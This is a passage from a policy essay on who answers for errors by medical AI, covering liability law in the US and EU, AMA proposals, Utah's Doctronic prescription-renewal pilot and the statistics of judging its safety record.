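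Rejecting the advice therefore costs her *pL* on average, and accepting it costs her (1 − *p*)*x*. Accepting is cheaper when *p* is greater than *x*/(*x* + *L*). That threshold is one half if she would bear the full cost either way, and one third if she would bear only half of the cost after agreeing with the AI.

When the advice is more likely right than wrong, accepting it serves both the doctor and the patient, at least if the two possible mistakes are equally harmful. Their interests conflict when the probability that it is right lies between the threshold and one half. Suppose the doctor sees the kidney result and thinks there is only a 40% chance that the proposed dose is correct. Rejecting it would cost her 0.4*L* on average and accepting it 0.3*L*, so she would be safer in court if she accepted it, even though rejecting it would be safer for the patient.

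The model leaves out much, including the doctor's conscience and the fact that most errors never lead to a claim. It also assumes that the court will divide the blame after she agrees with the software. Wei and colleagues propose that the software explain its reasons, so that a doctor can assess its conclusion as she would a colleague's. The experiments on automation bias suggest that explanations will not always have that effect. Changing *x* and *L* is a more direct remedy, and the current dispute over liability is partly about who should set them and at what level.

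### How American rules favour software that assists

Software that leaves the decision to a doctor can avoid some regulation that autonomous software faces. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. The FDA explained how it applies these conditions in revised guidance in January 2026.

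Renewal software that displayed the kidney results and the prescribing guideline beside its proposal might qualify. It would not qualify if it sent the proposal straight to the pharmacy, because no professional would review it. The company therefore has a reason to keep a doctor reviewing renewals, whether or not she makes them safer.

The condition requires the software to let a doctor check its reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee her the three minutes she needs to do so. A hospital could buy a product that avoided FDA review on this basis, then give her 30 seconds per case. Patients would then be using a product that the regulator had not reviewed and the doctor had little time to check. Green's objection to oversight policies therefore also applies to this route to market.

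Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, and that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. A new framework would still leave out much of the AI in hospitals, because the FDA's authority covers only medical devices. FDA review can also affect the family's case. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims about devices that have passed the agency's full premarket approval. Most AI tools reach the market by an easier route, so their makers generally cannot rely on that defence.

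Licensing law more clearly favours doctors. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress mentioned in an AMA resolution, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it. In November 2026 the AMA took the opposite position in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, which announces a policy that AI cannot be. However, a state can revoke a licence as a sanction, so refusing to license autonomous systems in any form would remove that option.

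Several states require that a human make any decision by an insurer to refuse to pay for care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another competent licensed professional to deny coverage on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review such denials individually. A New York bill, S7263, would instead let people sue a chatbot's operator for harm from advice that only a licensed professional may give. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not be a defence.

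Insurance denials are a better place for compulsory review than prescription renewals, because a rule can require review only when the software denies a request. If AI approves a scan, the patient gets it without delay, and doctors spend their time on the refusals. An insurer could still defeat the purpose by giving a doctor hundreds of refusals to review an hour. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that Senate Democrats introduced a resolution to roll back a pilot that uses AI to speed up advance decisions on whether Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, will cover a treatment. It cites a 2025 AMA survey in which 61% of doctors were alarmed by insurers' growing use of AI for such decisions.

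### The AMA's proposals for dividing responsibility

Doctors have long worried that they will be held liable for mistakes they could not prevent. In 2024 the FSMB stated that the doctor is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in JD Supra) and should be accountable for any harm. Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, voiced concern that doctors would be liable under this guidance and a new federal rule against discrimination in health care. In a survey the AMA (2026) published in March, 81% of doctors said they used AI at work, and they ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust.

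The AMA answered with several texts in October and November 2026. The first was the governance framework that Kallur summarises, which sets four criteria for accountability: authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A separate liability framework followed in late October. The AMA presents it as a call for clear accountability that would protect patients and support responsible innovation. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and objects to the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

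In the renewal case, the four criteria give a sensible but incomplete answer. The doctor had the authority to refuse the dose, but perhaps too little time to use that authority. The hospital controlled her workload and the connection to the laboratory. The company designed the software and could have added a rule about kidney function. The model supplier may have known that its model sometimes missed test results, but not that anyone was using it for prescriptions.

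A court would still have to decide how much each factor counts. Suppose it awarded $1 million and assigned 20% of the blame to the doctor, 50% to the hospital and 30% to the company. In some states, the patient's family could collect the full amount from the hospital, which would then have to recover the others' shares. In other states, each defendant pays only its own share, so the family would lose $300,000 if the company had gone bankrupt.

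The AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, went further on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. The AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the doctor when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants protection for doctors who use a product as intended, compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, and disclosure of each product's limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harm from tools whose use they require.

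There is good reason to protect a doctor from liability for an AI error she could not have detected. The AMA gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor has no way to verify the inputs. Blaming her would make her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person held responsible for the failure of a system she had little control over.

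Protecting doctors both when they follow AI advice and when they reject it could go too far. If a doctor faced no liability in either case, both costs in Wei and colleagues' model would fall to zero. This would remove her legal incentive to agree with the software, but also her legal incentive to check the kidney result. The AMA cannot easily argue, as Parsons and Rodman do, that doctors take more care because they are accountable for the result, while asking lawmakers to remove one of the main forms of that accountability.

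The conflict would disappear if lawmakers protected only reasonable conduct. A doctor would have a defence if she recorded a sound reason for rejecting the advice, or checked the information in front of her before accepting it, but not if she clicked past a result on her own screen. Malpractice law already provides something close to this, so the main benefit would be that doctors knew in advance what they had to do.

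The rule about compulsory tools also needs careful drafting, because a hospital could call the renewal software optional and still set a target that no doctor could meet without it. Liability should depend on whether the doctor had a practical choice about using it.

The AMA and the FSMB published the proceedings of a joint forum on 12 November as *AI and the Practice of Medicine*. According to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026), the proceedings set out priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The AMA can lobby legislatures to change who pays, but a liability shield would not by itself stop a licensing board from acting against a doctor who signed off on an AI's output without checking it.

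### The dispute between hospitals and AI companies

Hospitals do not want the liability that doctors are trying to shed. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, describing "a standoff" between health systems and the companies that develop the most advanced models over who will control AI agents and answer for them. Anderson says that in most states the health-care provider is liable when a patient is harmed, whether or not it used AI. Hospitals also fear that an agent will act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

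Much of the disagreement over liability is about who controls the system. A hospital decides which records an agent can read and whether it can send orders to the pharmacy. The model company may be able to update the model overnight, and it knows more about how the model fails. If neither can see what the other controls, each has a reason to say the other was better placed to prevent the harm. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally support making developers and vendors monitor how the systems perform, because many of the systems are opaque, which makes their flaws hard to identify.

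Private contracts will settle much of this dispute. Under an indemnification clause, a hospital might promise to reimburse the company for any damages it has to pay. If the family won $1 million from the company, the hospital would bear the loss. The family would be no worse off as long as someone paid, but the company would have less reason to add the missing kidney check, and a hospital with little bargaining power might accept a risk it cannot control. In KevinMD's *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), a doctor who once reviewed medical cases for the state of Texas makes a similar complaint about terms of service that leave clinical judgement to the user. He says that doctors who sign AI output take on a reviewer's liability without a reviewer's working conditions.

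Insurance may settle some questions before the courts do. Anderson told Newsweek that Utah was considering shared liability. He sees Doctronic's malpractice insurance for its prescription service as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some liability. An insurer could also refuse to cover a company that does not know how often its software makes mistakes.

An insurance policy designed for an individual doctor may be far too small for software. A doctor's errors usually harm one patient at a time, but a software update that caused the system to ignore kidney results for a weekend could injure 50. At $500,000 each, their claims would total $25 million. A policy that paid at most $3 million a year, a common limit for a doctor, would leave most of that unpaid. Lawmakers who adopt the AMA's proposal for compulsory insurance should therefore set the minimum coverage according to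 how many patients one fault could affect.

Billing could encourage hospitals to use AI without a doctor, even though liability rules give them a reason to keep one involved. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes an AMA proposal that would let hospitals bill for some clinical analyses that algorithms produce with no doctor involved at the time. Medicare has proposed its own temporary payment category, "Software as a Medical Service". Nursing organisations object that algorithms would have separate billing codes while bedside nurses would still have none.

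Payment is an effective point of control over medical AI. Medicare or a private insurer could refuse to pay for autonomous AI unless a named company or hospital had accepted liability and shown that it was insured. The AMA's temporary codes are already used to gather data on use and outcomes, which could help insurers price the risk. Being able to bill for a service does not determine who is liable if it causes harm, however, or make it lawful to provide, since a tool may still need FDA clearance.

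### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has done more to help patients sue the makers of AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even without negligence. A patient can also claim against the manufacturer of a defective component, which could include the supplier of an AI model.

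A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the maker presented it, its foreseeable use and other circumstances. Wei and colleagues point out that if diagnostic software misses a tumour, its maker could argue under this test that it performed poorly but was not unsafe. That argument would be weaker for software that issued a dangerous dose, but it could succeed for an assistive product whose instructions clearly said that a doctor had to check every result.

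Patients rarely used the previous product-liability regime. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 litigated cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, and attribute this partly to the cost of litigation, which rises with technical complexity. The new directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the defendant refuses or fails to comply. Courts can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is probably right. In the renewal case, the family could win without explaining the model's internal workings. But member states may let a maker argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, which would leave some patients harmed by unforeseeable errors without compensation.

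National law, rather than the directive, still governs whether hospitals and doctors are liable for ordinary carelessness. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, with rules on disclosing evidence and a presumption of causation, but withdrew it in 2025. A European patient may therefore find it easier to bring a claim against the software's maker than against the hospital that connected it badly.

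The EU's AI Act, by contrast, tries to prevent harm. The makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, stay alert to automation bias and override or stop them. Those who use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require someone to approve each decision, so it might be enough for a doctor to monitor the system and intervene when needed. European data-protection law is stricter in one respect, because it limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

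These oversight duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. The earlier date applies to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes software that triages emergency patients. European patients will have a stronger right to compensation from manufacturers before they have the full protection of the oversight rules.

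Becker's Hospital Review cites a survey, released by the World Health Organization's European office in November 2025, in which only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards that said who is responsible when an AI system makes an error. Legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to adopting AI in the same survey.

### Can the law provide accountability if no human decides?

Lawmakers could close much of the legal gap by making the company or hospital strictly liable, so that it must pay for harm from a wrong renewal whether or not it was careless. The family would still have to prove that the renewal was wrong and caused the death, but the hospital could not defend itself by showing that it had run a good silent trial.

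Strict liability would also give the company a reason to make the software safer. Suppose the software causes one serious injury in every 100,000 renewals, at an average cost of $1 million. If the company pays for every injury, injuries cost it $10 per renewal, and an improvement that prevents half of them would save it $5 per renewal. If patients can prove negligence in only one injury out of ten, the same improvement would save it 50 cents. The company could use the same calculation to decide whether a doctor's review prevents enough harm to justify her salary.

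But a rule that applied only to software could keep a more dangerous alternative in use. Suppose doctors working without AI injure three patients in every 100,000, and only one injury in ten leads to a payment. Their errors would cost the hospital $3 per renewal, compared with $10 for software that injured a third as many people. The real difference may be larger, because few victims of malpractice make a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined care in New York hospitals in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Someone persuaded by the argument from avoidable deaths could fairly object that strict liability for AI alone would lead to more deaths.

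Damages are also an imperfect measure of harm. Courts base much of an award on lost earnings, so the death of a retired patient may cost a company less than the death of a young one. Renewal software would mostly treat older people. A company that responded only to expected damages would invest too little in their safety, so regulators would still have to set minimum standards.

A compensation fund could treat patients more equally. New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for many injuries from medical treatment without proof of fault, and in return patients mostly cannot sue for compensatory damages. The United States runs a narrower fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. A fund for prescription errors could cover errors by both doctors and software, so that a hospital would have no financial reason to prefer the more dangerous of the two. The fund would have to charge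 higher contributions for products and hospitals with worse records. Otherwise it would do little to discourage carelessness, which is the weakness that the European viewpoint on psychiatric AI identified in no-fault funds.

A family can receive compensation without learning what caused the death. Strict liability may even reduce what they learn, since a company that must pay regardless of fault has less need to establish what went wrong, and a settlement can require both sides to keep quiet. In New Zealand, the Health and Disability Commissioner can investigate a complaint and publish findings whether or not the patient receives compensation. Lawmakers who allowed autonomous renewals could likewise require the company and the hospital to preserve their records, investigate every serious injury and give the family a written explanation from a named person.

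If these duties were in place and regulators could withdraw the software's permission, the law could provide explanation, sanctions and compensation without a human deciding each case. Compulsory insurance would ensure that compensation could be paid. No liability rule will satisfy people who think accountability also requires a doctor to have considered the individual patient. Others may think that a company obliged to pay compensation and a hospital obliged to explain what happened provide better accountability than a doctor who spends 30 seconds on each renewal.

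Few American patients have these protections today. A family whose relative dies after an autonomous renewal may have to prove negligence by a hospital that followed its own procedures, or a defect in software whose records the company holds. Until legislators change that, keeping a doctor involved helps patients legally by giving them a familiar defendant who usually has insurance. That advantage is a reason to reform the law, but it does not show that the doctor's involvement prevents errors.

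## Does safe use at one stage justify the next?

Utah could be the first state where a family has to bring such a claim. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctors check every decision at first, then review prescriptions after they have gone out, and finally review only a sample. The pilot follows the staging argument closely, so it is a good test of whether results under supervision can justify removing the supervisor.

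### How Utah's pilot works

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI authorise prescription renewals for 12 months, extendable once by up to a year. The state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for practising without a licence. Utah can't waive federal law, but according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

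A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds dispensing records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

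*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, lists 192 drugs, though other accounts give 190 or 191. The drugs range from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, blood thinners and several ACE inhibitors.

Under the agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before a prescription reaches the pharmacy. They review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals each month. Early reports in Becker's Hospital Review (*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*) and IT Brief UK said instead that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. That would require at least 2,250 reviews, because the agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes. Since the agreement counts only 250 patients across all 192 drugs, doctors would probably not see any renewals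 of some less common drugs before the software began issuing them alone.

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", but Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The published results therefore come entirely from this first phase.

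### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from a small sample over the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations. When they did not, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Doctors also agreed with 69% of the referrals and called the other 31% overly cautious.

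These figures imply that the AI recommended 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor accepted about 655 and questioned 65. The second doctor would have accepted about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither doctor was ready to approve on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor may withhold approval because a detail is missing, even when the prescription is safe, so 22 in 1,000 is not a rate of harm.

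The method behind the 97% figure favoured the software. A second doctor checked only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The second doctors overturned about two-thirds of the first doctors' queries, which suggests that doctors differ a good deal about what needs checking. If they had also examined the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, and automation bias may have made them more likely to agree with the software. The state has since started an independent review.

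About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and its supervisors as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside researchers have got unsafe output from Doctronic's service. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that the system can't issue controlled drugs. That reply is reasonable for honest patients, but good results with them would not show how the service handles people who try to misuse it.

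The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called on the state to suspend the pilot at once. The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal. They also promised that the software would have to show consistent safety before moving to the second phase. ACP urged the board to keep pressing for caution, and wants clear lines of responsibility and strong oversight before anyone considers reducing doctors' review.

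The state's answer defends the first phase well but not the later ones, because doctors make the pilot safe now and the plan would reduce their role. The agreement lists measures for the company to report at each phase, such as how often the software agrees with doctors, but sets no score that the software must reach.

### How many clean cases are enough?

If the software handled 250 cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be well above zero, because a fairly unreliable system will sometimes do this by luck. If *p* is the true rate of serious errors and the cases are independent, the probability of no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on *p* at the value that makes this probability 5%. That value is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

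For 250 clean cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't rule out a rate as high as 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals. One serious error among the 250 would raise the bound to about 1.9%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a fraction *c*, the bound becomes 3/(*c* × *n*), so missing half of the errors doubles it to 2.4%. The mammography experiments described earlier suggest that missing half is plausible.

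| Highest acceptable rate of serious errors | Clean cases needed if reviewers catch every error | Clean cases needed if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in 1,000 | 250 | 500 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The relevant row depends on the drug and on how often doctors make serious errors. If they made them in 3 of every 1,000 renewals, the 1,250 patients in the pilot's first two phases would be enough to show that the software was no worse, provided reviewers caught nearly everything. This supports Utah's plan, but 1,000 of those patients would receive their medicine before a doctor had looked at the case. The plan would also take a long time to establish a rate below 1 in 10,000. If doctors later reviewed 5% of renewals, the software would have to issue 600,000 before they had checked the 30,000 needed.

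The software can also be dangerous for one group of patients even if its average error rate is low. If 20 of the 250 patients had failing kidneys and the software made no serious error with any of them, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 14%. Repeat use, which Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare was "off the charts", also weakens the evidence, because a second renewal for the same healthy person adds less new information than a renewal for somebody else.

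The state could learn faster by choosing difficult cases. It could take the records of 300 patients with poor kidney function, remove the doctors' decisions and see what the software would do. A clean result would lower the bound for that group to 1%, whereas the pilot might need several thousand ordinary patients to include 300 like them. The state could also set a different requirement for each group of drugs. A few hundred clean cases might be enough for allergy tablets, which rarely do serious harm when wrongly renewed, but not for blood thinners.

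Utah has made its requirements more explicit in later pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the agreement with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments. To advance, the app must match the reviewing doctors' prescribing decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a reason a patient should not have the drug. Doctronic's renewals would fail the 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but would pass if either doctor's approval was enough. The state would have to decide in advance which standard to use.

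The rule about hard stops is less strict than it sounds. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors check only Nolla's first 100 patients before their prescriptions go out. If ten of those patients had a reason not to take the drug and the app caught all ten, it might still miss as many as 26% of such patients in future. That uncertainty may be tolerable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would not be for heart medicines.

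### Missing kidney results

In the renewal example, the patient's record contained the crucial kidney result, but the software in Utah might never receive such a result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, while a full health record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings and a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

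The reviewing doctor may be no better informed than the AI. When Doctronic's doctors judged a renewal appropriate, they relied on what the AI had gathered. If the kidney result was missing, the doctor and the AI could agree and both be wrong, and the case would still count towards the 91%. More reviews of the same kind would not expose the error. To find it, someone would have to obtain the patients' full records or check later who had gone to hospital.

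The office answers that doctors and pharmacists in ordinary care often work with little information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can give a 30-day emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary-care provider. The office also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with around 125,000 American deaths a year. It therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that it record why some decline.

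These are strong reasons not to compare the software with an ideal doctor. But the office concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. A pharmacist's emergency refill also lasts only until a doctor can act, whereas the software's renewals may replace a doctor's decision for months.

The office thinks the drug list reduces this danger because it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes ACE inhibitors, and doctors ordinarily check potassium and kidney function in patients who take them. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the office proposed requiring a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at about three months. The same requirement for ACE inhibitors would address the renewal example.

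It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that can cause fatal ones in people with damaged hearts. Few of the first 250 patients would have been taking it. If flecainide had stayed on the list, good results from patients on cholesterol tablets could have led to it being renewed without a doctor's prior approval. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs.

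### Who answers in the pilot

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI. Adam Oskowitz, its other co-founder, said "we will take the risk" of possible harm to patients, according to IT Brief UK. Under the agreement, injured patients can still sue the company. This is more than the Emanuel essay offered, and it fits the view that a company can answer for software in a doctor's place.

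Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" when the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed them in May. They also limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to claim over $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but a patient who read them could reasonably have decided not to sue.

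In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether Doctronic will bear the responsibility a doctor normally bears for a prescription. Courts have not settled the question because few patients have brought such cases. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum amount of insurance.

The pilot also allows a doctor to be named on a renewal without being accountable for it. Each renewal still carries a licensed prescriber's name, but the licensing division has agreed not to discipline her for lending her name, relying on the AI and having no direct contact with the patient. This protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone, but a patient who sees her name on the label may wrongly think that she considered his case and can lose her licence over it. Naming the company on the label would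 be more honest.

### Two narrower grants of autonomy

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary-care clinic take the photographs, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends retesting in 12 months.

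Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company that developed the system, and his colleagues tested it at ten American primary-care sites on 900 people with diabetes but no known history of diabetic retinopathy. The people who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training, much as ordinary clinic staff would. For comparison, an independent reading centre assessed the same patients using more extensive imaging. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (specificity). The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance.

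About 24% of the patients had the disease. For every 1,000 similar patients, the software would miss about 31 who needed a specialist and refer about 70 who did not. That error rate is far higher than 1 in 10,000, but the errors are easier to recover from than a fatal dose. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next annual test may catch a missed case, and a specialist will correct an unnecessary referral. Many people with diabetes also never get the recommended eye examination.

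The trial tested the system as clinics would use it, with no specialist correcting its answers. Its results therefore apply to autonomous use much more directly than those from Utah's first phase. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's performance and carries malpractice insurance for it. It can do so at a predictable cost because the task is narrow and the company has measured the software's error rate.

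Later evidence on access was encouraging. In a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes at Johns Hopkins, everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. But success with one product doesn't show that competing products work as well. In a 2021 study using images from 23,724 American veterans, the sensitivity of seven retinal screening algorithms ranged from 51% to 86%.

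UpDoc, the insulin software mentioned earlier, has authority over treatment only within the limits a clinician sets. This divides accountability sensibly, because the clinician can answer for the plan and the company can answer for whether the software followed it.

Insulin dosing is a better candidate for autonomy than it might seem, because the patient measures his blood sugar regularly and a dose that is too low shows up within days. The wrong dose of a blood-pressure tablet, by contrast, could go unnoticed for the full 90 days. Too much insulin can still cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar within hours, so a limit on the dose matters.

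The evidence that insulin dosing software benefits patients is better than the evidence that it is safe. In the 2023 trial, patients using a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose sooner, but the trial involved only 32 people over eight weeks, and 16 of them used the AI. Even if none of the 16 had suffered a particular serious harm, the trial could not have ruled out a rate of 17% over that period. Without a larger trial, much of the assurance of safety has to come from the limits the clinician sets.

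Utah could make prescription renewal more like insulin dosing by having a doctor approve a plan for each patient once a year. The plan would list the tests required before the software could renew the drug, and how recent they must be. The software would then work alone between visits, and the patient would have a doctor who had considered their case.

### Why good results may not carry over

A large sample makes a result less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't ensure that the result will hold in different circumstances. Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records, developed the sepsis model discussed earlier from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems, many more than the 30,000 cases in the table above.

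In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, but at Michigan the figure was 63%. The model missed most sepsis cases in this test, although it issued alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as a customer should before using it. If Epic was right, a new customer could not tell from the results at the first three health systems how well the model would work when first installed.

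Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024, researchers at Michigan reported a more basic problem with the original version. Over a patient's whole stay, it ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When they used only its scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, the figure fell to 53%. The model apparently looked accurate because it had picked up signs in the record that doctors already suspected the illness it was meant to detect.

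Something similar could happen with renewals. A recent prescription in Surescripts is now evidence that a doctor recently thought the drug suitable. If software issued most renewals, the record would increasingly show the software's own decisions, and a long history of renewals would no longer mean that doctors had kept the patient under review. Utah limits how many renewals a patient can receive without seeing a clinician. Utah should keep this limit even if the software performs well, because these visits add new information to the record.

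People may also behave differently once doctors stop reviewing renewals. A pharmacist who knows that a doctor has approved each one may check less carefully, and might not become more careful when the reviews end. Patients could learn which answers get a prescription approved fastest. The company would have more to gain from approving requests quickly, since no doctor would see most of the borderline ones.

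The patients will also change. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that people who choose the service may differ from other patients in unmeasured ways. Early users may be healthier and more comfortable with technology than the people who would use it if their clinic closed. Doctronic's earlier evidence has the same weakness. The company told the state that its AI's treatment plan had matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. That result may not hold for conditions such as kidney failure, because a patient whose kidneys are failing may feel well, whereas someone with a sore throat can describe most of what matters.

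Software updates can make an old safety record irrelevant. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors judged some referrals overly cautious. Those referrals make up about 9% of all requests, so approving them would raise the software's renewal rate from 72% to about 81%. The added renewals may be safe, but a good record on the easier 72% would not show that. Doctors should review the newly approved group separately before the change takes effect for unsupervised renewals.

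Results from renewals are even less useful for a different task. In October 2026, while doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal, Utah let Nolla Health's app issue first-time prescriptions for acne. A first prescription requires a judgement that a renewal doesn't, because no doctor has yet chosen the drug for that patient. The state could still defend the decision because acne creams are less dangerous than most of the drugs Doctronic renews, and Nolla starts with its own period of full review. On that view, the acne pilot is a new first stage, and its safety doesn't depend on the renewals.

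The state did learn something from Doctronic about running a pilot. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before getting state approval, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Lessons about supervision can carry over to a new product even when its error rate has to be measured from the beginning.

### What a logistics record can show

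A company that has used AI for years to plan deliveries can offer a hospital some relevant evidence. Its records may show how often the system failed, how quickly staff restored it and whether it coped with surges in demand. They may also show whether attackers got into it and, if so, whether the company told its customers promptly. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to keep test systems separate from live ones and to verify the integrity of its software. A delivery company could have years of experience with both.

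How a company handled past incidents may be the most useful part of its record. Suppose a software update sent 500 parcels to the wrong depot. A hospital could ask how the company found the fault, whether it could identify every affected customer, and how long it took to return to the earlier version. Staff would need the same abilities if an update made prescription-renewal software ignore kidney results, so a company that could not trace the parcels should not be sending medicines to patients.

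Good performance in logistics can't show that software can detect when an ACE inhibitor has become dangerous. Ten million deliveries without a serious error would put the upper bound on the rate of serious errors in similar deliveries at 3 in 10 million. They would provide no bound for prescriptions, because no number of deliveries tests the software on patients with failing kidneys.

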